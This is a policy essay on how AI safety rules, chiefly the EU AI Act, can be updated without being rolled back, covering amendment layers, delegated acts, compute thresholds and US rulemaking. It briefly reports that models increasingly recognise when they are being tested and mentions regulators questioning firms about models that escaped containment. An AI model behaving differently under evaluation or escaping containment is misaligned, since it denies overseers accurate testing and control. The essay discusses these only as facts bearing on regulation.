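# How to design AI safety rules that keep up with capabilities without being weakened

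## Why AI rules must change and how change becomes rollback

AI safety rules are requirements that aim to reduce the chance of artificial intelligence causing serious harm. Some are laws. The broadest, the European Union's AI Act, regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose and general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, according to their capabilities. Other rules are commitments that companies write for themselves. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated a safety framework, a document that sets out which capabilities trigger which safeguards, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment by more than 100 independent experts.

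Every AI safety rule describes the technology as it stood on some date, and the technology then changes. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act had no chapter on general-purpose models. The Council and the Parliament had to add one before the final version came out in July 2024, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026.

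A safety rule can fail in two ways. It can become outdated, so that it covers the wrong models or requires precautions that no longer work. The AI Act's test for models that pose "systemic" risk, for example, uses a compute threshold (an amount of arithmetic used in training) that dates from 2023, as *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) points out. Or officials can revise the rule until it protects little. Repeal is the extreme case. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) describes President Biden's 2023 executive order on safe AI as already rescinded. Keeping a rule up to date requires a power to revise it, and officials can use the same power to weaken it.

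### How quickly rules go stale

In March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, which builds reasoning tests for AI, launched ARC-AGI-3 and reported that the leading models scored under 1%. By 3 September, when the foundation published *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, one model had reached 62.7%.

Tests of AI capabilities also become outdated. METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, estimates the length of task that an agent can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes human experts. On 8 May 2026, fourteen months after introducing the measure, METR added a notice to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. A legislature that had adopted the measure as a legal trigger in 2025 would have needed a replacement by then.

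AI systems also help build their successors. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI said that in mid-August its researchers were each running more experiments than at any time since it began counting in January 2025, and that agents now did much of the troubleshooting. People still set the priorities, and more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Legislation is slower. The last provisions of the AI Act will apply in August 2028, seven years after the Commission proposed it.

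### The five parts of protection

Revisions to a rule need to be judged against a fixed standard, which is the rule's protective intent. This intent consists of the harm lawmakers adopted the rule to prevent and the level of protection they meant it to give. The level of protection is hard to observe directly, but it has five parts that anyone can look up in a text or ask a regulator about.

| Part | Question to ask | How protection can fall |
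|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Which companies, products or models does the rule bind? | A threshold rises, or an exemption widens |
| Duties | What must they do? | "Must test" becomes "should consider testing" |
| Timing | From what date? | The date moves back |
| Enforcement | Who checks, with what powers and staff, and what follows a breach? | Fines shrink, or the regulator loses its inspectors |
| Evidence | What information do regulators receive? | Companies send a summary in place of test results |

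These parts can change separately. The AI Act's duties for providers of general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, but the fines for breaking them did not apply until a year later. Anyone who checked only coverage, duties and timing during that year would have thought the protection was complete.

The loss of evidence is the easiest part of a rollback to overlook, because removing a reporting duty hurts nobody immediately. But later revisions of the rules depend on that evidence. Bommasani and colleagues found that AI companies had no established transparency norms and were opaque in key areas. They recommended outside evaluation, whistleblower protection and a system for reporting harmful incidents. Without such reports, a regulator cannot show that a threshold is too high or too low, so companies that want a threshold raised should also want the reports.

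### Recalibration, simplification, delay and rollback

People who amend a rule rarely say they are weakening it, so an amendment's name is poor evidence of what it does. Four kinds of change are worth distinguishing by how they affect protection.

- Recalibration alters a number, a metric or a definition so that the rule gives the same protection in new conditions. Example: lawmakers lower a compute threshold because developers can now reach the same dangerous capability with half the computation.
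- Simplification cuts the cost of complying and leaves all five parts as protective as before. Example: a company files one incident report through a single portal where it used to send the same report to three authorities.
- Delay moves a date and changes nothing else. Example: the EU's 2026 amendment of the AI Act postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.
- Rollback lowers the protection a rule gives, whatever its authors call it. Example: American lawmakers cut back the bank stress tests in the Dodd-Frank Act, the statute that followed the 2008 financial crisis, although Coffee (2018) thought them among its most useful provisions.

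The line between delay and rollback is not always clear. A delay removes protection temporarily, but it becomes a rollback if it is extended repeatedly or if products sold in the meantime stay exempt permanently.

Recalibration and rollback can be even harder to tell apart. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which the United States passed in 2002 after a run of accounting scandals, required outside auditors to vouch for companies' internal controls. In 2010 Congress exempted the smallest firms. Roberta Romano, in *Regulating in the Dark and a Postscript Assessment of the Iron Law*, treats the exemption as a small and overdue correction. The exemption narrowed the law's coverage, but whether it lowered protection depends on whether those audits had been preventing any fraud at small firms, which can't be determined from the amendment's text.

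### Why protection tends to erode

In *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State* (2004), the political scientist Jacob Hacker found that American social programmes covered a declining share of the risks people faced, even though other scholars had concluded that the programmes largely survived attempts to cut them. Coverage declined because work and family life had changed while the programmes had not, which Hacker called drift. Policy drift in safety rules is a fall in protection that happens because the world changes while the rule's text stays the same.

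Hacker argues that much drift is deliberate. A minor clause in a 1974 law on employee benefits exempted health plans financed directly by employers from state regulation. Companies rushed to set up such plans and then had only to stop Congress from revising the clause, which was fairly easy given their lobbying strength and the slowness of American lawmaking. Opponents can therefore weaken a rule by blocking updates to it, without anyone voting for less protection. Hacker also cautions against assuming that every gap is deliberate.

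AI testing rules could drift in this way. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed. The tests that a law requires before release would then be less reliable, even though the law's wording had not changed.

Hacker expected drift where officials have little discretion to adapt a policy and the political system makes formal amendment difficult. Where amendment is difficult but officials have wide discretion, he expected "conversion", in which those who run a policy use its unchanged text for other ends. Giving an agency freedom to update a rule therefore reduces the risk of drift but increases the risk of conversion.

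Rules can also fall behind even when nobody blocks changes, because legislators work more slowly than engineers. Writers on technology law call this the pacing problem, which is also the subtitle of *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (2011). The cause is partly procedural. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) describes the "ossification" of American rulemaking, in which agencies must clear so many analytical and legal hurdles to change a rule that they avoid changing it and rely on guidance documents and informal enforcement instead. Gary Marchant accepts a similar outcome for AI in *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem*. He considers soft law, meaning codes and guidelines without direct legal force, far from perfect but better than the alternatives. Soft law is quicker to change, but that also makes it quicker to weaken.

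Speed alone would not be enough, because rule-makers also need to know what harms a technology causes. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described what later writers call the Collingridge dilemma. Early in a technology's life, society could still control it but knows too little about its harms to justify doing so. The harms become clear only after wide deployment, when businesses and habits depend on the technology, and "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes much the same problem for AI, which it calls the "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act early may adopt useless or harmful measures, and those who wait for conclusive evidence may leave societies exposed.

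Genus and Stirling complain that people often cite Collingridge's dilemma but engage little with the rest of his work, including his remedies. He advised decision-makers to keep several technical options open, avoid depending on any one, and prefer decisions that are easy to correct. Applied to AI rules, this is an argument for acting before the evidence is complete and designing the rules from the start so that they can be corrected.

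When rules are corrected, the industry they govern can come to steer the changes, a process called regulatory capture. The economist George Stigler gave the idea its best-known form in 1971, when he wrote that "regulation is acquired by the industry and designed and operated primarily for its benefit". The usual explanation is that a few companies each have a great deal at stake in a rule while members of the public each have very little, so the companies put more effort into influencing it. Regulators who lack technical knowledge also turn to the industry for it. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that capture need not involve corruption. It adds that technology companies have rarely lobbied for new rules to shut out competitors, though large ones have turned existing rules to their advantage. That is a reason for caution about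 the version of the theory in which incumbents want more regulation, but it doesn't address the version that matters most for rollback, in which they want less.

John Coffee (2012), in *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank*, described how such forces produce a cycle, which he called the "Regulatory Sine Curve". Investors are scattered and badly organised, so the financial industry usually dominates financial rulemaking. After a crash, public anger makes it worthwhile for a few politicians to organise investors, and a strict law passes. Then attention fades and the industry regains its position. Regulators implement the law with growing hesitation, enforcement weakens, and finally the legislature cuts back the law itself.

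He thought rules against systemic risk, the danger that one failure spreads through the whole financial system, were especially vulnerable to rollback. Even groups that normally speak for investors may oppose these rules, since limits on risk can reduce lending and jobs. The people whom AI safety rules protect are at least as scattered as investors, and most of them will never know that a rule protected them from harm.

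Coffee traced the cycle through two statutes, Sarbanes-Oxley and Dodd-Frank. In 2018 he wrote that American policy since 2012 had moved almost entirely toward deregulation. His account is an interpretation of one industry in one country, and it may not apply neatly to AI. The EU's AI Act did not follow an AI disaster, so its support had no peak of public anger to fall from. Such a law might lose support sooner because it never had an aroused public behind it, or it might lose support more gradually, and the financial cases don't show which is more likely.

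### The case against rules that only tighten

Romano read the same two statutes and came to nearly the opposite conclusion. Under what she calls the "iron law" of financial regulation, Congress legislates in a crisis, before anyone understands its causes, and adopts proposals that advocates had already prepared, many of them for other problems. Mistakes are inevitable under that uncertainty, and American checks and balances make them very hard to undo. *Further Assessment of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation*, a postscript to her earlier article, describes a "one-way regulatory ratchet" in which each crisis adds a layer of rules and the accumulated rules work less and less well.

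In Romano's examples, Congress took eleven years to make fairly small changes to the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977, and decades to repeal the separation of commercial from investment banking, despite substantial agreement that both laws had problems. Dodd-Frank required 400 sets of rules, and within a year regulators had missed 104 deadlines. The governance requirements of Sarbanes-Oxley had little research behind them and apparently did nothing to help financial firms through the crisis of 2007 to 2009, yet they remained law. Romano wants crisis legislation to include sunset clauses, which end a rule on a set date unless lawmakers renew it, and to allow waivers and small experiments. She defended the iron law again in 2024, in *Empirical Foundations of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation*.

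Dickinson applies this kind of argument to AI and takes it further. He argues that legislators cannot gather the detailed, shifting knowledge they would need to write good rules for a new technology. Rules written too soon may lock in early designs, discourage experiment and entrench the large companies that helped to shape them. He would mostly rely on general law, such as liability for negligence and fraud, which courts adapt case by case. This is persuasive for the problems he discusses, such as defamation by chatbots and deceptive design. It is weaker for severe and irreversible harms, because courts mostly act after someone has been hurt. Anyone who rejects his conclusion still has to deal with legislators' limited knowledge, and making rules correctable is a better response than relying on luck to get them right.

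Coffee did not deny that reform laws contain flaws. He replied that deregulatory laws do too, and that the flaws in reform laws usually disappear quickly in the later part of the cycle. That conflicts with the eleven years and the decades that Romano reports, but some of the conflict arises because they measure different things. Romano counts the years until Congress amends a statute, while the decline Coffee describes begins earlier, with hesitant implementation and slack enforcement, neither of which needs a vote. They can therefore both be right about the same law, whose text stays long and expensive to comply with while the protection it was supposed to provide weakens.

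## Deciding which parts of a rule may change and who may change them

Romano gives examples of laws that proved too hard to correct, and Coffee gives examples of protections that were lost too easily. Both problems are affected by an early design choice about which parts of a rule only a legislature can amend and which parts an official can amend within months. The usual advice is to put the rule's protective intent in the parts reserved for the legislature and the technical detail in the parts an official can amend. Legislators then have to vote in public to abandon the goal, while an agency can replace an obsolete test without waiting for a new law.

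EU product law has worked roughly this way since 1985. Under the "New Approach", as the European Ombudsman describes it, legislation contains only "essential requirements", and European harmonised standards supply the technical details. The EU treaties similarly let the Commission use delegated acts to amend only the "non-essential" elements of a law.

Under *Article 51* of the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", and changing that criterion would take legislation. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, but the European Commission can change that number by delegated act.

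Sorting provisions this way is hard because much of a rule's protection can depend on a detail. If the Commission multiplied the number in Article 51 by a hundred, the duties would apply to far fewer models, even though the concept would be unchanged. Vague goals have a related weakness. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, so whoever defines "appropriate" decides how much protection the rule gives. A useful test for any provision is to imagine that an opponent of the rule could rewrite only that provision. If that would remove most of the protection, the provision belongs in a layer that is hard to change, or in an easier layer with strict limits on what a change may do.

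### The layers of the AI Act

The articles contain the prohibitions, the main duties, the dates and most of the enforcement powers. The Commission proposes any change, and the Parliament and the Council must both agree to it. The original Act took more than three years. The Council settled its position in December 2022 and the Parliament in June 2023, and they reached a deal that December, according to European Sources Online. The first amendment was much quicker. The Commission proposed it on 19 November 2025, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the high-risk duties were due to apply. Articles are hard to change when the institutions disagree, but eight months can be enough when they agree and a deadline is close.

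Annexes are lists and specifications attached to the articles, and who may change them varies. Annex III lists the uses of AI that count as high-risk, such as screening job applicants. The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) explains that the Commission can add a use by delegated act, but only within the annex's eight existing areas and only if the new use is at least as risky as those already listed. The Commission can also remove a use, under conditions meant to preserve the overall level of protection. Adding a ninth area or changing the prohibited practices in Article 5 requires legislation.

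The Commission may not yet be able to update Annex III. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 7* gives 2 December 2027 as the date this power takes effect, because the power is in a part of the Act that the 2026 amendment postponed. On that reading, more than three years of the Commission's five-year delegation will have passed before it can add any uses.

Implementing acts set uniform details for carrying out the law. The Commission drafts them, and a committee of member-state representatives votes on them. *Chapter XI*, in the law firm Hannes Snellman's edition of the Act, reproduces the procedure. A qualified majority against a draft blocks it, although the Commission can take it to an appeal committee. The Parliament can object that a draft exceeds the Commission's powers, but it cannot veto the draft. These acts can greatly affect enforcement. One draft, according to Digital Watch's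 *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules*, covers how the Commission will evaluate general-purpose models and select independent experts to help, and what procedural safeguards companies will have before a fine.

Guidelines explain how the Commission reads the Act. The Commission must involve the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, but nobody can veto the result. The Court of Justice can still reject the Commission's reading. In principle the Commission can change guidelines quickly, but it can be slow to issue them. It published guidelines on prohibited practices in February 2025 but was still preparing those on classifying high-risk systems in May 2026.

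Codes of practice describe how companies can meet their duties. Independent experts drafted the one for general-purpose models between September 2024 and July 2025, with comments from model providers, academics and civil society groups. Providers that choose to sign can use the code to demonstrate compliance, but if they opt out of a chapter, they can't use it for that chapter's subject, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Under the amended *Article 56*, the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for general-purpose models, encourages the review and adaptation of codes. The Commission can find a code inadequate, and companies can undermine one by refusing to sign it.

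The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC write harmonised standards at the Commission's request. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that EU officials attend the responsible committee's meetings but do not draft. The Commission checks each finished standard against the AI Act and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Following the standard creates a presumption of compliance only after that publication, and no code of practice can offer this presumption. The Commission can therefore stop a standard from having legal effect, but it cannot make the standards bodies work faster. The first standard for the AI Act appeared in October 2026, more than three years after the Commission's request. As a fallback, the European Commission's *Article 41* text allows the Commission to set "common specifications" itself by implementing act when certain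 conditions are met.

The same gap in protection can sometimes be closed in several layers of the rules. The Commission found many incidents of AI-made political disinformation that fell within one of Annex III's areas but did not clearly match any listed use. It could interpret an existing entry on influencing elections to include some of them, an option it plans to consider in its guidelines. It could also add a new use by delegated act or propose a ban. The Commission concluded that two existing prohibitions did not apply to AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent. Only legislators can amend Article 5, so a ban on these systems had to wait for the 2026 amendment and has applied since 2 December 2026.

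The parts that are harder to change are generally reviewed less often. Under the European Commission's *Article 112* text, the Commission reviews the list of high-risk uses every year, but the area headings only by August 2028 and every four years after that. The prohibitions are an exception, because they are in the layer that is hardest to change but the Commission still reviews them every year.

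### How a delegated act passes under Article 97

Delegated acts are the European Commission's main tool for updating the AI Act, and *Article 97*, as amended in July 2026, sets out how the Commission may use them.

1. The Act gives the Commission the power for five years. For most subjects the period began on 1 August 2024. For two powers that legislators added in 2026 it began on 27 July 2026. One of these allows the Commission to limit duties for products that other EU laws protect at least as well.
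2. Before adopting an act, the Commission consults experts whom each member state designates.
3. As soon as it adopts the act, it notifies the Parliament and the Council simultaneously.
4. The Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, and an objection from either blocks the act. Either can extend the period by three months. If both tell the Commission that they will not object, the act can enter into force sooner.
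5. At least nine months before the five years end, the Commission reports on the delegation. The power then renews tacitly for another five years, unless the Parliament or the Council opposes this at least three months before the end. For the original powers, those dates fall around November 2028 and May 2029.
6. The Parliament or the Council can revoke the power at any time. Revocation normally takes effect the day after its publication, but delegated acts already in force remain valid.

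If neither the Parliament nor the Council objects, a delegated act enters into force and the Commission's power to adopt such acts renews. Either institution can veto an act, but the voting thresholds make this hard. The Parliament needs a majority of all its members, so absences and abstentions count in the act's favour. In July 2022, an objection to a delegated act that classed some gas and nuclear investments as sustainable got 278 of the 353 votes it needed. The Council needs a qualified majority, which for an objection means at least 20 of the 27 states with 65% of the EU's population. A note from the Council of the EU describes a delegated act that went ahead after a complaint that the Commission had not respected an agreement between the institutions on how to handle such acts. Too few governments supported an objection, and a request for more time did not win the simple majority it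 needed.

Silent consent suits a rule that has to keep pace with technology, because necessary updates take effect even if legislators pay them little attention. But it helps rollbacks just as much. Neither the Parliament nor the Council can amend a delegated act, so each must accept or reject all its changes together. Revoking the Commission's delegated power is also a poor remedy for an act that has already lowered protection. The act stays in force and the Commission loses the power to reverse it, so restoring protection requires ordinary legislation. A designer more worried about rollback than delay could keep silent consent for acts that add duties and require a vote in favour of acts that remove them.

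### Moving a duty to another layer

Officials can also change who controls a duty, or how strictly it binds, by moving it between layers. The European Union's 2026 amendment does this several times.

AI built into machinery would have fallen directly under the AI Act's high-risk articles. Legislators instead moved machinery to a part of Annex I where most of those articles do not apply, and told the Commission to add matching requirements to the EU's machinery regulation by delegated act. These must apply by 2 August 2028 and provide a level of protection "consistent" with the AI Act. But the Commission will now write, in an annex, requirements that legislators had fixed in articles, and the Parliament and the Council will have two months to object instead of the three they would have under the AI Act.

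The rules on codes of practice moved in a different direction. The Commission could previously approve a code by implementing act, which gave member states a committee vote. It now publishes its own assessment, taking "utmost account" of the AI Board's opinion. The amendment's justification is that codes have limited legal effect and create no presumption of compliance, so formal approval is not strictly necessary. That is reasonable as far as it goes, but member states can now only advise on a code through the Board.

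A smaller change concerns the plans that providers of high-risk systems must make for monitoring them after sale. The Commission previously had to adopt a binding template for these plans, but must now publish guidance with a voluntary one by 2 September 2027. Providers must still have a plan. If regulators receive plans that are too different to compare, they will have lost evidence because of the change. Otherwise, it will have been a simplification.

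### Rulemaking by American agencies

In the United States, Congress passes a statute and an agency fills in the details with regulations. For most regulations, the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 requires notice and comment. The agency publishes a draft, accepts written comments from anyone, answers the significant ones, and publishes a final rule with its reasons, normally at least 30 days before the rule takes effect. Courts can strike down a rule if its reasoning is poor. These steps, along with White House review of important rules, produce the ossification that Dickinson describes.

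Rulemaking procedures also slow down repeal, because an agency must go through the same steps to cancel a rule as to make one. In 1981 the federal traffic-safety agency cancelled a requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court held that the agency had acted unlawfully, partly because it had never explained why it did not require airbags alone. A new administration can still undo a safety rule, but it must give reasons that would hold up in court.

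Under the Congressional Review Act of 1996, Congress can cancel a recent rule by joint resolution, which the Senate can pass by simple majority after limited debate. The president must sign the resolution, or Congress must override a veto. Presidents rarely agree to cancel their own agencies' rules, so the Act matters mostly when the White House changes party, and rules from the last months of an administration are the most vulnerable. Congress used the Act successfully once before 2017 and sixteen times in 2017 and 2018.

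When Congress cancels a rule under the Congressional Review Act, the agency may not reissue it in "substantially the same" form unless Congress passes a new law. An objection under Article 97 of the EU AI Act has no such effect, and the Commission can try again the next month. The American restriction does more harm to safety rules than to most others, because a first attempt at regulating a new technology is likely to need a second. But Congress can also use the Congressional Review Act to undo a rollback. In 2021 it restored limits on methane from oil and gas sites by cancelling the rule that had removed them.

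*Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) limited what agencies can do with old statutes. For forty years, under *Chevron* deference, courts had accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. The Supreme Court ended that doctrine, and judges must now decide for themselves what the law means. If an agency wanted to treat a downloadable AI model as a "product" under a 1970s safety statute, a plausible argument might once have been enough, but the agency would now have to convince a judge that its reading is the best one.

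The decision still allows Congress to give agencies room to update rules. The majority accepted that a statute can authorise an agency to define a term or fill in details. Courts then check that the agency stayed within its authority and reasoned properly. Drafters of an American AI law who want an adjustable threshold should therefore write the power to adjust it into the text and name the agency, the quantity and the purpose, much as Article 51 does.

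*Loper Bright* also makes it harder for a new administration to weaken a law by reinterpreting it. Under *Chevron*, an administration could replace its predecessor's reading of a law with a weaker one if both were reasonable. A court's own reading is more stable. Agencies have lost some freedom both to stretch old laws over new technology and to narrow them, and the net effect on AI safety depends on how much Congress is willing to legislate.

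### The short life of Executive Order 14110

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, without a vote in Congress or a comment period. The order used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industrial mobilisation, to require companies developing the most powerful models to report to the federal government on their training and safety test results. Until the Commerce Department set a different definition, the requirement applied to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. President Trump revoked the order, along with dozens of others, on 20 January 2025, his first day in office. Three days later he told officials to review everything agencies had done under it and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy.

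Some of what agencies had started under the order survived. The Commerce Department kept its testing body, the AI Safety Institute, and in June 2025 renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The reporting duty fared worse. In September 2024 the department had proposed a regulation that would have required quarterly reports, but it had not finished the regulation when the administration changed. A final regulation would have stayed in force until the department repealed it, although Congress could have used the Congressional Review Act to overturn one issued so late.

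Executive orders are easy to adopt, and some last for decades. Executive Order 12866, which President Clinton signed in 1993 to govern White House review of regulations, has outlasted five changes of president because leaders of both parties found it useful. Biden's AI order lacked that support. The 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal it, and President Trump revoked it, which a president can do to any executive order with little difficulty. An order can still be a sensible first step, as long as officials immediately begin work on the regulation or statute that should replace it.

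### Comparing the instruments

Procedure largely determines how quickly an instrument can change and how long it is likely to last. Exposure to lobbying is harder to judge. Legislatures attract the most lobbyists, but they also attract journalists and organised opponents. Stigler's account of capture suggests more worry about technical venues, where companies can send experts and the public isn't watching. Company safety frameworks are a separate case because the regulated company writes them. The last column below is an inference about exposure based on who takes part in each procedure, not a measure of influence.

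| Instrument | Speed | Durability | Exposure to lobbying |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU article | Eight months to more than three years | High, unless the Parliament and the Council agree on a change | Heavy, but largely in public |
| EU delegated act | Drafting time plus up to six months for objections | Medium; a later delegated act can reverse it | Medium; the Commission drafts and few outsiders follow |
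| EU implementing act | Usually months | Medium; the Commission and a committee can replace it | Medium; governments vote, with little publicity |
| EU guidelines | Months, sometimes more than a year | Low; the Commission can rewrite them | Medium to high; no outside veto |
| EU code of practice | About nine months for the first | Low; companies can decline to sign | High; the companies that it covers help to shape it |
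| EU harmonised standard | Years | Medium; slow to replace | High; industry supplies much of the expertise |
| US statute | Often years | High | Heavy, but largely in public |
| US agency regulation | Often more than a year | Fairly high, after an exposed first few months | Medium; comments are public, but companies can also sue |
| US executive order | Days to months | Low; one signature ends it | High; access to the White House matters most |

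## Setting and moving the thresholds that decide who is covered

A threshold is the measured value above which a company, product or model falls under a rule, so moving it changes who has to perform the duties. Article 51 of the EU AI Act sets one at 10^25 FLOP, and the Commission has a delegated power to change it. Governments began lobbying over that power before the duties that depend on the threshold took effect. *EU threshold for AI models with 'systemic risk' needs reviewing, France urges* (Bertuzzi and Comte, 2025) reported in January 2025 that France had asked for a new threshold by August.

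### What a threshold can measure

Lawmakers want the strictest duties to fall on the most dangerous models. Nobody can measure a model's danger directly, especially before the model exists, so lawmakers choose something measurable that tends to correlate with danger.

| Measure | When a regulator can know it | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training ends | Capable models that needed little compute |
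| Tested capability | After training | Abilities that the tests do not reach |
| Revenue | After the financial year | Rich start-ups with few sales |
| Number of users | After release | Harm that needs only a few users |
| Designation by a regulator | Whenever the regulator has evidence | Models that the regulator has not examined |

Training compute has become the usual measure for AI thresholds because developers know it early. They reserve computing capacity long in advance, so the AI Act's recitals (its explanatory paragraphs) expect a company to know before training ends that it will cross the threshold, as the law firm Pinsent Masons notes. Large training runs also use a lot of power, which makes them hard to hide. But governments have no independent way of checking developers' compute figures. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that the EU, American and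 British approaches all relied on figures that developers report themselves.

American state laws combine compute with other measures. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, covers models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU threshold, and counts later fine-tuning towards the total. Its heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed that December, also uses 10^26 FLOP. A revenue test spares universities and small firms, but an AI company can raise billions from investors and train a very capable model before it sells much. In a report to Newsom three months before SB 53 became law, Bommasani and colleagues called thresholds imperfect but necessary and advised policymakers to prepare to replace the metric as well as the number.

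The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, imposes its strictest duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. That figure represents a tenth of the EU's population, and the Commission must adjust it if the population changes by 5% or more. The formula works because legislators decided what the number stood for, and because population is easy to count and changes slowly. The threshold in Article 51 has no such agreed meaning, and it isn't tied to a quantity that is as easy to count or as slow to change.

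### How Article 51 works

The provider of a model above the 10^25 threshold can try to rebut the presumption that the model has high-impact capabilities, and the Commission can give systemic-risk status to a model below the threshold.

1. The provider notifies the AI Office within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it has.
2. It may argue that its model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk. The argument has to rest on what the model can do, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), and the burden of proof lies with the provider.
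3. The Commission considers how far the model's compute exceeds the threshold, along with anything else that affects its capabilities.
4. If the Commission rejects the argument, the model has had systemic-risk status since it first met the condition, as Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains. A provider therefore gains no time by contesting.

The right to rebut affects how low a threshold can reasonably be. If rebuttal works, the developer of a harmless model covered by a low threshold has to do some paperwork, but it has to meet the full set of duties if the Commission rarely accepts rebuttals or takes a year over each.

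Designation addresses the opposite error, where a dangerous model falls below the threshold. The Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from a scientific panel of independent experts. Annex XIII lists criteria for it to consider, such as the model's size, training data, test results and reach. Under a second presumption, a model's reach gives it a high impact on the EU market once it has 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

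The Commission did not appoint the panel until June 2026, so nobody could send an alert during the first ten months of the duties. The panel has since helped write the AI Office's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about models that escaped containment, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The Commission's account of that meeting, held on 23 November 2026, does not mention any qualified alert.

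Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on provider duties for its changes if they use more than a third of the original model's training compute. Pinsent Masons reports that if the company can't find out the original figure, the threshold for a systemic-risk model is a third of 10^25 FLOP.

Article 51(3) requires the Commission to amend the thresholds "when necessary" for them to "reflect the state of the art". Ansari observes that the Act contains no formula for doing so. It also sets no deadline, so the timing is left to the Commission. The European Commission's consolidated text gives two examples of developments that might justify a change, algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the compute threshold, because developers can reach a given capability with less compute. But better hardware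 makes compute cheaper, so more developers exceed the threshold with unremarkable models, which is a reason to raise it.

### How many models exceed 10^25 FLOP

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, has identified 33 publicly disclosed models that it estimates took at least 10^25 FLOP to train, and it could not rule out another 22. The newest models on the list date from mid-2025, so the current number is almost certainly higher. In April 2026 Bertuzzi wrote that tens of models would pass the threshold in the following months.

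The list includes models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, as well as one from the Saudi oil company Aramco and two from the French company Mistral. Epoch gives a numerical estimate for 25 of the 33, and only two of those, xAI's Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, are above 10^26. If the Commission had raised the threshold to the American number in mid-2025, the presumption would have stopped applying to the other 23, including both Mistral models and GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released only that February.

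These figures are rough because many developers no longer disclose training compute, and Epoch often infers it from benchmark scores. When Epoch tested this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. An error that large can change whether a model near the threshold is covered. Epoch put Inflection-2.5 at exactly 10^25, but the model's developer said it had used 40% of GPT-4's compute, which implies 8.4 × 10^24.

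The number of models above the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP is also likely to grow. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above it by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The 2027 figure was 10 in its pessimistic scenario for AI investment and 80 in its optimistic one. If the middle projection is right, about as many models will exceed the American threshold at the start of 2027 as exceeded the EU's in mid-2025.

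A longer list of covered models is a problem for a small regulator. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes the unit that oversees systemic-risk models as small for its task and cites a recommendation of at least 160 staff by 2030. If the same few inspectors have to watch 60 models instead of 15, each model gets less scrutiny even though the rules cover more models.

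### What the Commission decided and put off

By July 2025 both France and Germany wanted a higher threshold, to ease the burden on their own companies. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that experts also supported a revision, together with a rebuttal mechanism. They included Yoshua Bengio, an AI pioneer known for his warnings about the technology. The Commission preferred to keep the question separate from its wider simplification of EU digital law, which was sensible because a threshold is easier to judge on its own than as part of a package of concessions.

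In early February 2026, the Commission drew up an internal list of priorities for the year that included a review of the compute threshold, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). It put work on the criteria for systemic risk on a separate list of "de-prioritised" items, and it was uncertain whether those would still appear in 2026. Two months later, Bertuzzi found that the Commission had not committed to any update, although experts and national governments had urged one. On 27 July 2026, six days before the Commission gained the power to fine providers, Article 51 still contained the original threshold.

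Critics who agree that the compute threshold is outdated disagree about whether it covers too many models or the wrong ones. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) lists efficiency gains, distillation (training a small model on a larger one's outputs) and reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) as developments that undermine it. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, argue that a compute test overlooks small systems built deep into critical infrastructure while catching large models that few people use. (This is the law professor Philipp Hacker, not Jacob Hacker, who wrote about drift.) Raising the threshold would address the complaint that it covers too many models, but it would overlook even more small systems.

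### The arithmetic of updating

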